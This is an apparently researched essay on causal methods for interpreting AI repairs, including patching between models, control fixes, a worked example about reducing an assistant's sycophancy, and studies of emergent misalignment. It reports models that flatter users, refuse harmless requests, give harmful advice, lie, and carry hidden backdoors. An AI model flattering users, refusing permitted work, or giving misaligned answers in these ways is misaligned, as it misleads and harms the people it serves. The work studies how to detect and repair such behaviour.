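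Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute Makelov's interpretation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) reports one of Wu and colleagues' arguments, that the directions still let researchers predict and manipulate the model. This is a good argument for using the directions to control the assistant, but it doesn't help investigators find out what the assistant was doing before anyone intervened.

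### Ablating learned features

The variables in these experiments came from a hypothesis about a particular concept. Researchers can avoid choosing the concepts first by taking their variables from a sparse autoencoder, which writes a layer's activations as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each f is the strength of a feature, each v is its direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Ablating feature 1 removes f₁v₁ and leaves all the other terms as they were.

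Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use this in a repair method called SHIFT. They estimate how much each feature contributes to a classifier's decisions and read text that activates the most important ones. They then ablate the features that a person judges irrelevant to the task, and optionally train the classifier further.

The test task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by recognising gender. The researchers trained classifiers on top of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and found 67 and 46 important features respectively. They judged 55 and 43 of these irrelevant, mostly because they concerned gender. They then tested the classifiers on biographies in which gender and profession were independent. The table gives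 the percentage of cases in which the classifier's answer matched the person's profession or gender. A classifier that doesn't use gender should match the person's gender about 50% of the time.

| | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 |
| Same number of random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 67.3 | 82.3 |
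| Irrelevant features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 |
| Irrelevant features ablated, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 |
| Neurons most responsible for gender ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 65.1 | 84.3 |

This is better evidence for a diagnosis than a successful retraining would be. The ablation acted on the suspected features themselves, and ablating random features had no effect. Retraining only the final classifier on the same biased data did not make it rely on gender again.

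In the last row, the neurons that contributed most to recognising gender also helped to recognise professions, so ablating them was fat-handed. The ablation worked much less well than SHIFT, even though the researchers had used the unbiased data to choose the neurons.

The features were not perfectly separate either. In Gemma, after the researchers ablated them, the classifier was 76.0% accurate on professions until it was retrained. Since the researchers retrained only the final classifier, the information about professions must have survived in the activations, in a form the old classifier couldn't use well. A single feature is naturally inactive on most texts, but a biography on which 43 relevant features are all inactive may be unlike anything the classifier has seen. The term ε may also contain information about gender that nobody can read or ablate.

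### Choosing a few attention heads

The method in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* uses attention heads as its variables. It starts with pairs of prompts, such as requests for criticism of a haiku that the user either loves or hates, and the model's reply to each. The researchers run the model on the first prompt with one head's output copied from the second, and compute

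score = log P(reply to the second prompt) − log P(reply to the first prompt)

A high score means that the head moves the model toward the reply it would give to the other prompt. The score covers the whole reply, which suits behaviours such as flattery that no single word reveals. After scoring every head on 50 pairs, the researchers steer the highest-scoring heads.

They tested several ways of steering on 1% to 100% of the heads, at ten strengths. In Qwen-14B, steering with a difference between averages reduced sycophancy in 78% of cases on average when they chose the heads by the causal score, compared with 66% for heads chosen by probes and 64% for random heads. These averages understate the differences between methods because they include runs that steered every head, where the choice of heads makes no difference. Choosing heads by probes sometimes worked as well or better. When the researchers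 made Qwen write in verse by overwriting the heads' outputs with an average, they succeeded in 45% of cases with heads chosen by probes and 20% with heads chosen by the causal score.

The scoring is a clean experiment on one head, because it copies in a natural value and changes nothing else at that point. But a head can represent more than one concept. A head that only represents the user's mood would differ between the two haiku prompts, and it could score as highly as a head that affects whether the model flatters. The steering is less clean, since it changes many heads at once by up to ten times the natural difference. It counted as successful if the reply pointed out more flaws or offered more suggestions than the original. A model that had become harsher toward everyone would also pass this test, so the result doesn't show that the heads control sycophancy in particular.

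### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Researchers can also make retraining more precise. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, find the sparse autoencoder features that represent an unwanted concept and ablate them while fine-tuning the model.

The two-weight network from the discussion of training shows why this can work. Ordinary training left most of the fault in w₁ and changed w₂ to cancel it. If the developers hold h₂ at zero during training, the gradient for w₂ is zero, so w₂ can't change. Training then has to reduce w₁ to zero, which is the surgical repair. The output stays correct after the developers stop the ablation.

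They have to ablate the right variable, though. If they hold h₁ at zero instead, the output is already correct during training, so no weight changes and the fault returns as soon as they stop ablating it.

Casademunt and colleagues report that their method completely removed the unwanted correlation in a gender bias task. It also succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of a second task, in which the model saw two multiple-choice questions at once and had to learn to attend to the intended one. Each failure could mean that the researchers ablated the wrong features, or that the model learned the unwanted behaviour by a route those features didn't cover.

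Paired training runs can test the effect of ablating features during training, as well as the effect of the data. If only the copy trained without the ablation acquires the unwanted behaviour, those features played a part in how the behaviour developed. A third copy, trained with random features ablated, would show whether any disturbance of that size has the same effect. But the ablation changes what the model learns, so the comparison doesn't identify what produces the behaviour in a model that has finished training.

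### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even a well-chosen variable may not be the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough for them to examine every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. For example, a network could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or it could check separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

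The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own. They found 85, and on average each had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical steps. They then took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of matches per network rose from 8 to 3,700.

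Whether an intervention is surgical can depend on which account of the network's computation we use. Suppose a neuron matches the step "at least one input is 1" in one account and "only the first input is 1" in another. Setting the neuron to 1 then intervenes on a different concept in each account, and a side effect in one may be part of the target in the other.

The networks were extremely simple, with only two inputs, each 0 or 1 plus some noise, so few tests could distinguish two explanations. Training a network on more logical functions at once reduced the number of acceptable explanations, up to about four functions. But the problem remained in a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, whose last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

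Méloux and colleagues accept that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. For those who want a single explanation, choosing the simplest wouldn't be enough, because simplicity didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They think it more promising to account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out, and to require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

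A more flexible way of reading concepts from activations makes the problem worse. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible function is allowed, then under five assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that each layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs, and that for any desired output, each layer has some activations that would produce it. A sufficiently complicated function can then compute from the activations what the algorithm would do, and produce new activations that make the network give the matching answer.

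Their experiments went further than the theorem, since some of the networks couldn't do the task. They tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store". A flexible function reached 100% accuracy on models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, so the function must have supplied the algorithm. Rotations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's own ability at the task.

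Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem guarantees a matching function exists, but doesn't guarantee that researchers could use limited data to learn one that works on new inputs. They describe the guaranteed match as an extreme form of overfitting. Testing on new prompts is therefore useful, though it didn't expose the random models.

Restricting the search to rotations avoids this triviality but misses any concept that a network stores in a more complicated way. It doesn't rule out dormant routes, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 was a weighted sum of activations.

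### What investigators can check once the variables are fixed

An intervention is surgical only with respect to a chosen set of variables. Makelov and colleagues' tiny network is an example. They point out that rotating its three hidden units turns the misleading direction into the one that carries x, and the third unit then belongs to the pair of directions whose effects cancel. The network's inputs and outputs provide no reason to prefer either description. In GPT-2 there is a reason to prefer the original description, because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components, such as a feed-forward block and the running list.

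Once the investigators have chosen a layer and a rule for reading each concept from it, they can compute whether the target took the intended value and whether the other variables in that layer stayed the same. They can also compare the altered activations with those from thousands of real prompts. Makelov's team did something similar when they plotted the feed-forward block's output and found that, after the patch, it separated the two kinds of sentence strongly and in the opposite direction from before.

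Researchers can also test whether the method could have succeeded even if the network did not use the proposed algorithm. For the flattering assistant, they would swap the agreement variable between prompts where the algorithm predicts a change in the output, and between prompts where it predicts none. They would compare the effect with that of copying the whole state, then repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search does as well there, its success on the trained assistant is weak evidence about how the assistant produces flattery.

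Two teams might choose different variables and both meet the requirements for a surgical intervention. They could then look for an edit and a prompt for which their accounts predict different replies, and run the model. If they can't find such a pair, they disagree about how to describe the network, and neither can claim that its fix confirmed its account of the cause over the other's.

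## Learning from fixes that are not surgical

Few repairs meet all four requirements for a surgical intervention. But a company that repairs a model usually still has the old version and can run both repeatedly on the same prompts. If certain assumptions hold, investigators can then divide the effect of a fat-handed fix among the things it changed.

### Patching between the old model and the fixed one

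The researchers who studied the flattering assistant measured only two of the four combinations of feature and habit, but they can produce the other two by patching between the versions. First they set the agreement feature in the old assistant, at every token, to its strength in the retrained assistant on the same text, and flattery falls from 40% to 31%. Then they restore the feature's old strength in the retrained assistant, and flattery rises from 4% to 9%.

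Patching therefore gives two possible values for the feature's share of the 36-point fall, 9 points in the old model and 5 in the retrained one. The difference, 5 − 9 = −4, is the interaction, which is how much the effect of one change depends on whether the other has happened. It is negative because the two changes overlap.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The company would have gained 9 points by changing only the feature, and it would lose 5 points if the feature came back. The average, 7, is one way to split the overlap, but it doesn't predict the result of either experiment.

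An interaction can also be positive. Suppose changing the feature alone had lowered flattery from 40% to 38%, adding the habit alone had lowered it to 36%, and both together had lowered it to 4%. Changing the feature would then account for a drop of 2 points in the old model and 32 in the retrained one. Investigators who patched only into the old model would have dismissed the feature, even though the repair depended on it.

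The method assumes that a direction in the activations means the same thing in both models and that the patched hybrid still works normally. *Same Targets, Different Computation* tested the first assumption by rotating one model's activations to match the other's as closely as possible. The average interaction hardly changed, from 1.609 to 1.615 in the raw scores a model gives to possible next words. The study also checked that patching a model's own activations back into it reproduced its output exactly, but acknowledges that a company would not deploy a hybrid.

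The interaction between early and late layers varied widely. In five pairs of base models and instruction-tuned versions, swapping in the tuned late layers raised the relative score of the tuned model's preferred word by 0.76 after the base model's early layers and by 2.44 after the tuned early layers. Most of the late layers' effect therefore depended on changes to the early layers. In a version of Llama fine-tuned on mathematics, the same swap raised the score on mathematical prompts by 3.43 after the base early layers and by 3.28 after the tuned ones, so the effect was about the same with either.

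Patching between models goes back at least to Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied why fine-tuning Llama-7B on arithmetic made it better at tracking objects. Their prompts listed the contents of seven boxes and ended with a phrase such as "Box F contains". The original model gave the right object 66% of the time, and two fine-tuned versions did so 82% of the time.

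They identified four groups of attention heads that do this task, then copied each group's outputs from a fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name brought the original up to the fine-tuned level. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped considerably. The two gains overlap because the fetching heads use the position that the others pass on, so their sum is more than the whole improvement.

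The result doesn't show which weight changes produced the improvement, because the fetching heads come last in the chain and their outputs carry the effects of every earlier change. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the general point that patching activations between models shows where information takes effect, and proposes patching weights to look for its source. The same caution applies to *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which patched one whole layer of activations at a time between a base model and a preference-tuned one. Each layer's activations reflect changes in earlier layers, so the layers' effects can't simply be summed.

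Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, patched in both directions. While a transformer writes a reply, its attention heads read stored information about the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache. The researchers trained three models in twelve behaviours, then let each original model write while reading the fine-tuned model's cache, and the reverse. This gave four kinds of result:

| | Fine-tuned model needs its own cache | Fine-tuned model can do without it |
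|---|---|---|
| Its cache is enough to produce the behaviour in the original model | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests, sycophancy | Reasoning step by step (Llama) |
| Its cache is not enough | Harmful advice (Qwen, with the last prompt token left out) | Extracting records, converting spelling to pronunciation |

The top right and bottom left cells show why patching in only one direction isn't enough. In the top right, patching into the original model suggests that the cache accounts for all of the behaviour, while patching into the fine-tuned model suggests that it accounts for none. In the bottom left, the cache has no effect by itself, but the behaviour disappears without it. A higher learning rate or full fine-tuning moved behaviours such as answering in German toward the top right cell.

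Sycophancy is in the top left, but patching strongly affected it only when the patch covered more of the cache, including the reply tokens. Patching only the prompt would have led an investigator to underestimate how much the stored activations contributed to the sycophancy.

Patching can also show that a fix worked without changing what investigators thought had caused the problem. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether statements, some of them negated, were true. A probe could read the truth almost perfectly from every model's activations, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect it. Further training fixed the answers. An investigator who had blamed the errors on ignorance might have taken this as confirmation, even though the models already had the information.

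Laubrock then swapped activations between versions of a model at chosen tokens. From the middle layers onward, the repair was in the activations at the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer. In the earlier layers, the statement's activations also contributed to the repair, strongly in one of the four models traced.

### A targeted fix that worked by another route

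The investigators in the flattery example trained on the model's replies, but they might expect better evidence from training that acts directly on the suspected mechanism. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3% of 1,074 such questions correctly and did worst when the answer was more than a year ahead.

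Earlier work had found that the model does such sums by representing numbers as positions around circles. On a circle with ten positions, for example, 3 and 13 are in the same place. The model's circles were blurred, so Todd's team fine-tuned it with a loss that measured only how far the activations in layer 18 were from ideal circles, not whether the answers were correct. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly higher than the 71.9% from the best ordinary fine-tuning.

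Fine-tuning sharpened the circles, as intended, but the sharper circles alone could not account for the better answers. The improvement therefore does not confirm that blurred circles caused the errors. When the researchers copied only the circle coordinates from the fine-tuned model into the original, accuracy rose to 37.3%, a gain of one point compared with 37 from the training. Copying the same number of randomly chosen directions also had almost no effect, but copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the improvement.

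A second task gave a similar result. The model had to break lines of text at a fixed width, and it counted characters using positions along a helix. Training only the helix reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but copying the improved helix into the original model reduced it only to 12.9. Removing the helix from the original model made its errors much larger, so the helix matters to the task. Investigators who call the helix "the cause" would need to say whether they mean the cause of the behaviour or of the improvement.

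These patches went into the original model, so they don't rule out a positive interaction. If sharp circles help only together with the other changes, restoring the blurred circles in the fine-tuned model could lower the score by far more than one point.

### Measuring the side effects

In the flattery example, the feature accounts for 9 points and leaves 27 unexplained, so the investigators must look for what else the retraining changed. They could start, as Todd's team did, with the directions in which the two models differ most. They could also train a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from both models' activations at once. Some of its features describe only the old model, some only the new one, and some both. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that a crosscoder may be a roundabout way to find a hidden behaviour when the change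 itself is what matters.

Investigators can interpret a difference by passing it through the model's final step to see which words it favours, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* did. But the size of a difference may not match its effect on flattery, so investigators still need to patch each candidate.

Sometimes researchers can measure an off-target variable but can't patch it, perhaps because the fact-checking habit is spread over many layers. They can then try Scheines's remedy, which is to compare cases where the feature differs but the habit doesn't. The two finished models provide no such cases, but checkpoints saved during the retraining might.

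The comparison can mislead if something unmeasured affects both the habit and the flattery. Suppose a lightly retrained version checks facts only when the user's error is glaring, while a fully retrained one always checks them. If the investigators pool all replies that show a strong fact-checking habit, the lightly retrained version's replies will mostly be about glaring errors. The assistant may be less likely to flatter users about glaring errors anyway, so the lightly retrained version will look better than it is. Comparing the two versions on the same prompts avoids this.

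Investigators can also estimate how much a side effect distorts their result. Let α be how much the retraining weakens the feature, and let δ be how much it strengthens the habit. Let β be the reduction in flattery from each unit of weakening in the feature, and γ the reduction from each unit of strengthening in the habit. If these effects are linear and simply add up, the total reduction is

αβ + δγ

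As in the earlier instrumental-variable example, dividing the total by α then gives too large an estimate of the feature's effect:

β + δγ/α

Suppose α and δ are both 0.5, β is 0.2 and γ is 0.6, in some standard unit. The total reduction is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Dividing by 0.5 gives an estimated effect of 0.8 for the feature, four times its true effect of 0.2.

Because the investigators have measured δ, they can correct the estimate if a separate experiment measures γ. They subtract 0.6 and get 0.2. If they don't know γ, they can still work out how large it would have to be to change their conclusion. Here β = 0.8 − γ, so the feature's effect is positive unless γ is at least 0.8. They can then use evidence to argue about whether γ could plausibly be that large.

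Eberhardt points out in *Weak Interventions and Instrumental Variables* that experimenters can create instruments by making soft interventions. A developer could do this by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide whether to steer, although the exclusion condition would still have to hold.

### Comparing different fixes

Two fat-handed fixes can be more informative than one if they change the variables in different proportions. Suppose that the investigators also try ablating some features, which weakens the agreement feature as much as the retraining did but has a smaller effect on the habit:

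| Fix | Weakening of the feature | Strengthening of the habit | Reduction in flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Ablation | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

Taken separately, the two fixes give estimates of 0.8 and 0.32 for the effect of the feature. If the effects are linear, this disagreement shows that at least one fix has a side effect. Both fixes weaken the feature equally, so the 0.24 difference in flattery must come from the 0.4 difference in the habit. Dividing 0.24 by 0.4 gives γ = 0.6, and putting this into either row gives β = 0.2.

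This assumes that the feature and the habit are the only important variables. To test that, the investigators can try a third fix that weakens the feature by 0.2 and strengthens the habit by 0.6, which should reduce flattery by 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. A reduction of 0.55 would mean that they had missed a variable or that the effects don't simply add up. Agreement between fixes is good evidence only when their side effects differ, because five more rounds of the same retraining would probably change both variables in the same proportions and give the same wrong estimate of 0.8 each time.

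Eberhardt and Scheines considered how many experiments it takes to work out the whole causal graph of N variables when nobody knows beforehand which ones affect which. In the worst case the numbers are:

| Interventions in each experiment | Experiments needed | With 8 variables | With 1,024 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, hard or soft | N − 1 | 7 | 1,023 |
| Several independent hard ones | log₂(N) + 1 | 4 | 11 |
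| Several independent soft ones | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hard interventions need more experiments than soft ones because each cuts off its target's usual causes. An experimenter who takes full control of both X and Y learns nothing about whether X affects Y. Soft interventions leave the usual causes in place, so she can nudge every variable in the same experiment, using a separate coin toss for each. If X and Y are directly connected and the toss that nudges X also shifts Y, then X affects Y rather than the reverse.

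The single experiment doesn't necessarily take less work, since it needs more data and more complicated statistical tests. All these results assume that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, that causal paths never cancel exactly, and that the graph contains no loops. Causal paths may cancel exactly in a network with backup components or bypasses. Hard interventions also work better when there are hidden common causes.

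Eberhardt and Scheines's results depend on the interventions being independent, and a fat-handed intervention breaks that independence. Suppose a developer steers eight features with eight separate coin tosses, and the directions for agreement and warmth overlap. The toss for agreement also shifts warmth. If only warmth affects flattery, the toss for agreement will correlate with flattery anyway, and the developer will wrongly conclude that agreement affects flattery.

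She can sometimes remove the overlap with features she knows about. In the earlier two-activation example, the direction for agreement was (1, 0) and the direction for warmth was (0.6, 0.8). Adding the vector (0.8, −0.6) raises the agreement reading by 0.8 and leaves the warmth reading unchanged, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. She can't do this for every feature when a layer has more features than activations, or for features she doesn't know about.

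When investigators don't know what a fix changed, they can treat its targets as another unknown. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets*, by Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, presents a method for this, motivated by fields such as molecular biology, where researchers add chemicals to cells without knowing exactly what the chemicals affect. The algorithm compares data from before and after the interventions and finds which combinations of causal graph and targets could have produced both. Not knowing the targets usually leaves more possible graphs than knowing them would, and never fewer.

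One of their examples closely matches the assistant's case. In one account, the feature causes flattery, some unmeasured variable affects both, and the retraining directly changed only the feature. In the other, flattery causes the feature, perhaps because the feature reflects a decision to flatter that the model has already made, and the retraining directly changed both. The figures from before and after the retraining fit either account. If the investigators knew that the retraining had directly changed only the feature, the fall in flattery would rule out the second account.

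The algorithm relies on comparisons like the earlier test of the exclusion condition, which the retrained assistant failed when its feature was on. Investigators can repeat that test without the full algorithm, this time restoring both the feature and the habit to their state before retraining. If the rate of flattery returns to 40%, the two variables are enough to explain the change on those prompts.

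### Control fixes

Researchers often have to find out what an intervention does before they can use it in an experiment. Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, give the example of testing whether depression causes insomnia by treating patients with an antidepressant. The result means little until someone checks whether the drug itself makes people sleepy. They also describe Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet's dispute over whether life can arise from lifeless matter. Heating air should kill any organisms in it, but it might also destroy something in the air that gives rise to life, so the two sides disagreed about what the experiments had changed.

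Investigators can study a fix's side effects in a model by using control fixes, which resemble the real fix but leave out the part that is supposed to matter. Controls also help to estimate the chance that a fix works when its diagnosis is wrong, which the Bayesian calculation in the discussion of successful fixes left open. Suppose investigators try ten fixes aimed at unlikely mechanisms, and eight reduce flattery as much as the real one. The chance is then roughly 0.8, and the real fix's success is almost no evidence for its diagnosis.

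The simplest control is the same amount of training on unrelated data. *Same Targets, Different Computation* trained Llama on computer code and on biomedical text to test whether further training of any kind would create the interaction between early and late layers. Both models improved in their own subject by nearly 5%, but on the general prompts their interactions were −0.002 and 0.018, compared with up to 2.2 in the instruction-tuned versions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses a closer control, comparing models trained on harmful advice, some of it medical, with one trained on harmless medical advice, so the subject alone can't explain a difference.

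Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI texts to a model's training data. The model got better at telling the two apart in newspaper and textbook texts, but its answers on chat messages became inverted, and it tended to rate the human texts as more likely to be AI. The rest of the training data was identical, so the extra examples caused both changes. The investigators of the assistant should likewise test their controls on more than one kind of conversation.

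To test whether reduced warmth explains the fall in flattery, the company could add a control in which it trains the assistant on replies that are less warm but still don't correct the user. If flattery falls as much as it did with the corrected dialogues, the original success doesn't favour the agreement feature over warmth. If flattery hardly falls, and the investigators have checked that the control did reduce warmth, they can put less weight on warmth.

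Repeating each fix with several random seeds shows how much of a difference could be due to chance. *Same Targets, Different Computation* trained models to give identical answers in four formats. One group received ordinary format instructions, and the other received made-up codes such as "DAX". Learning the codes increased the interaction in all six pairs of runs, but the increases in the three Qwen pairs were 3.1, 9.5 and 4.1. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but someone with only one pair could have misjudged its size by a factor of three.

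Investigators can also vary the dose. If the retraining works through the feature, flattery should fall as the feature weakens, and it shouldn't fall before then. Suppose that the company saves the assistant at several points during the retraining, and that partial changes have proportional effects:

| Training steps | Agreement feature | Fact-checking habit | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Full strength | Absent | 40% |
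| 100 | Full strength | Half strength | 24.5% |
| 200 | Half strength | Full strength | 6.5% |
| 300 | Off | Full strength | 4% |

Flattery fell by 15.5 points in the first 100 steps while the feature stayed the same, so the feature can't explain that part of the fall. This doesn't show in the before-and-after comparison, which includes only the first and last rows. Comparing doses is less useful when two variables change together at every step, because the table would be consistent with either one being the cause.

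Loos and Eberle also varied the dose, by patching the cache one token at a time. For the behaviours that transferred, most of the shift came at a few tokens, especially those in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the fixed markers around the user's message. These tokens were identical in every training example. A gradual dose can thus also show where to look for the mechanism. However, Loos and Eberle measured how closely the model's word probabilities matched the other model's, which isn't always the same as measuring the behaviour itself.

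### A protocol for the flattering assistant

The investigators could put these methods together as follows:

1. Before retraining, list the variables that might affect flattery, such as the agreement feature, warmth and the length of replies, and decide how to measure each one. Set aside some of the test prompts until the end.
2. Retrain the assistant with three different seeds, saving several versions along the way. Train three controls for the same number of steps, one on ordinary conversations, one on polite replies that don't correct the user and one on replies that are merely shorter.
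3. Compare the rates of flattery. Suppose that the three repaired models flatter 3%, 4% and 5% of the time and the controls 39%, 34% and 38%. Further training, politeness and brevity then explain little of the fall.
4. Patch the agreement feature in both directions between the old model and each repaired one, and patch a random direction by the same amount for comparison. In the example this shows that most of the fall has another source.
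5. Look for that source in the largest differences between the models' activations. This leads to the fact-checking habit, which accounts for 31 points when patched into the old model and 27 when removed from the repaired one.
6. Patch the feature and the habit together into the old model. If flattery falls to 4%, the two are enough to explain the repair. If it falls only to 12%, something else accounts for the other 8 points.
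7. Repeat steps 4 and 6 on the prompts set aside at the beginning.

The investigators could then report that retraining reduced flattery by 36 points, of which the agreement feature accounts for 5 to 9 and the fact-checking habit for 27 to 31. If they could take only one step beyond the original comparison, they should choose the fourth. It requires no further training and would have been enough to correct their original claim that the feature was the cause.

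## A test case: broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning, and its repairs

The flattering assistant is invented, so we know what caused its flattery, but investigators of a real failure have no such answer to check against. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. It is a useful real case because researchers have tried many different repairs on it.

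Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). An answer counts as misaligned if a second model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values and at least 50 for coherence. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) reports that the original rates of misaligned answers were 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

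### The training data as the cause

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second control had the same replies as the original data, the flawed code alone can't explain the effect, and the reason for writing it seems to matter.

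This is a sound experiment on the data, but later results limit its conclusion. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational dataset and reworded the test questions to resemble a teacher's request. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while those trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. In Nadaf's experiments on the smaller Qwen2.5-14B, models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the insecure code.

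Insecure code is one of many datasets that cause the effect. Turner and colleagues (2025) used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) summarises their results, including a model with 14 billion weights that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained 99% coherent. They also produced the effect with a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. The effect therefore doesn't require a large change to the weights. However, later layers can respond to a small change in many ways, and the adapter doesn't show which of those responses matters.

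The data need not be harmful either. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote the same content either as advice or as computer code. The code versions produced less misalignment, with an average difference of 52.5%.

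### Steering against a persona

Wang's team at OpenAI proposed that a language model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make bad advice more likely. Those characters also misbehave in other ways, so the model becomes misaligned in general. The team calls the internal features that represent such characters persona features.

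They looked for these features in GPT-4o as follows:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations.
2. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then picked the 1,000 features whose activity on 44 test questions had risen most.
3. They added each feature to the original model and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
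4. They subtracted these features from the misaligned models, which then misbehaved less.

The most effective feature, called "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several other features relate to sarcasm. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation distinguished every misaligned model examined from the models trained on correct answers.

This is better evidence than a successful retraining, because steering the same features causes misbehaviour in the original model and reduces it in the fine-tuned ones. But the team chose the ten features for their steering effects, so the strength of those effects is partly a result of the selection. It also based the steering strength on how far it could steer before the model became incoherent, so steering may have changed the features more than fine-tuning did. Returning the features only to their strength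 before fine-tuning would show how much of the misalignment they account for.

A single persona also seems too simple an explanation. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more crimes but not state more falsehoods, whereas steering with a satire feature did produce falsehoods. None of the fine-tuned models showed the same mixture of misbehaviours as steering with any one feature produced.

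*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four other models. Steering with single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates of misbehaviour. Fine-tuning had also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. This weakening is a second possible cause of the misbehaviour, and subtracting a villainous feature might compensate for it, much as one route in the two-weight model cancelled the fault in the other.

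### One direction or several

Soligo and colleagues (2025) suggested a simpler target. They calculated a "misalignment direction" as a difference between average activations, and found that models trained on different bad data had similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8. In a useful test, a direction taken from one fine-tuned model could also reduce misbehaviour in others. However, Syed (2026) notes in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* that all of these models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family.

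Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied training data, using one Qwen model and one Olmo model:

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
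| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Replacing medical advice with opinions about music barely changed the direction when both were written as conversations, but rewriting the advice as code changed it much more. Like other contrastive vectors, these directions may therefore reflect the form of the training data as well as misalignment.

Li's team then ablated directions in an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing a direction taken from a second model, which had the same original weights but was trained on insecure code, raised the rate to 15.28%. Ablating a random direction would show whether the rise came from something specific to the insecure-code direction or from disturbing the model at all.

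Syed included such controls. He fine-tuned four small models on insecure code and counted how many of their answers to 115 non-coding questions contained code or references to it. Subtracting each model's own direction reduced the count by 21 to 51 answers. In three of the four models, random and perpendicular directions of the same length had almost no effect. In the fourth, Gemma, the result depended on the random seed.

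He also used a regression to translate directions from one model to another. In 6 of the 12 pairs, the translated direction reduced the count by 13 to 46 answers. Random or perpendicular directions did about as well, so the reductions show only that the receiving models were easy to disturb, not that the models shared a mechanism.

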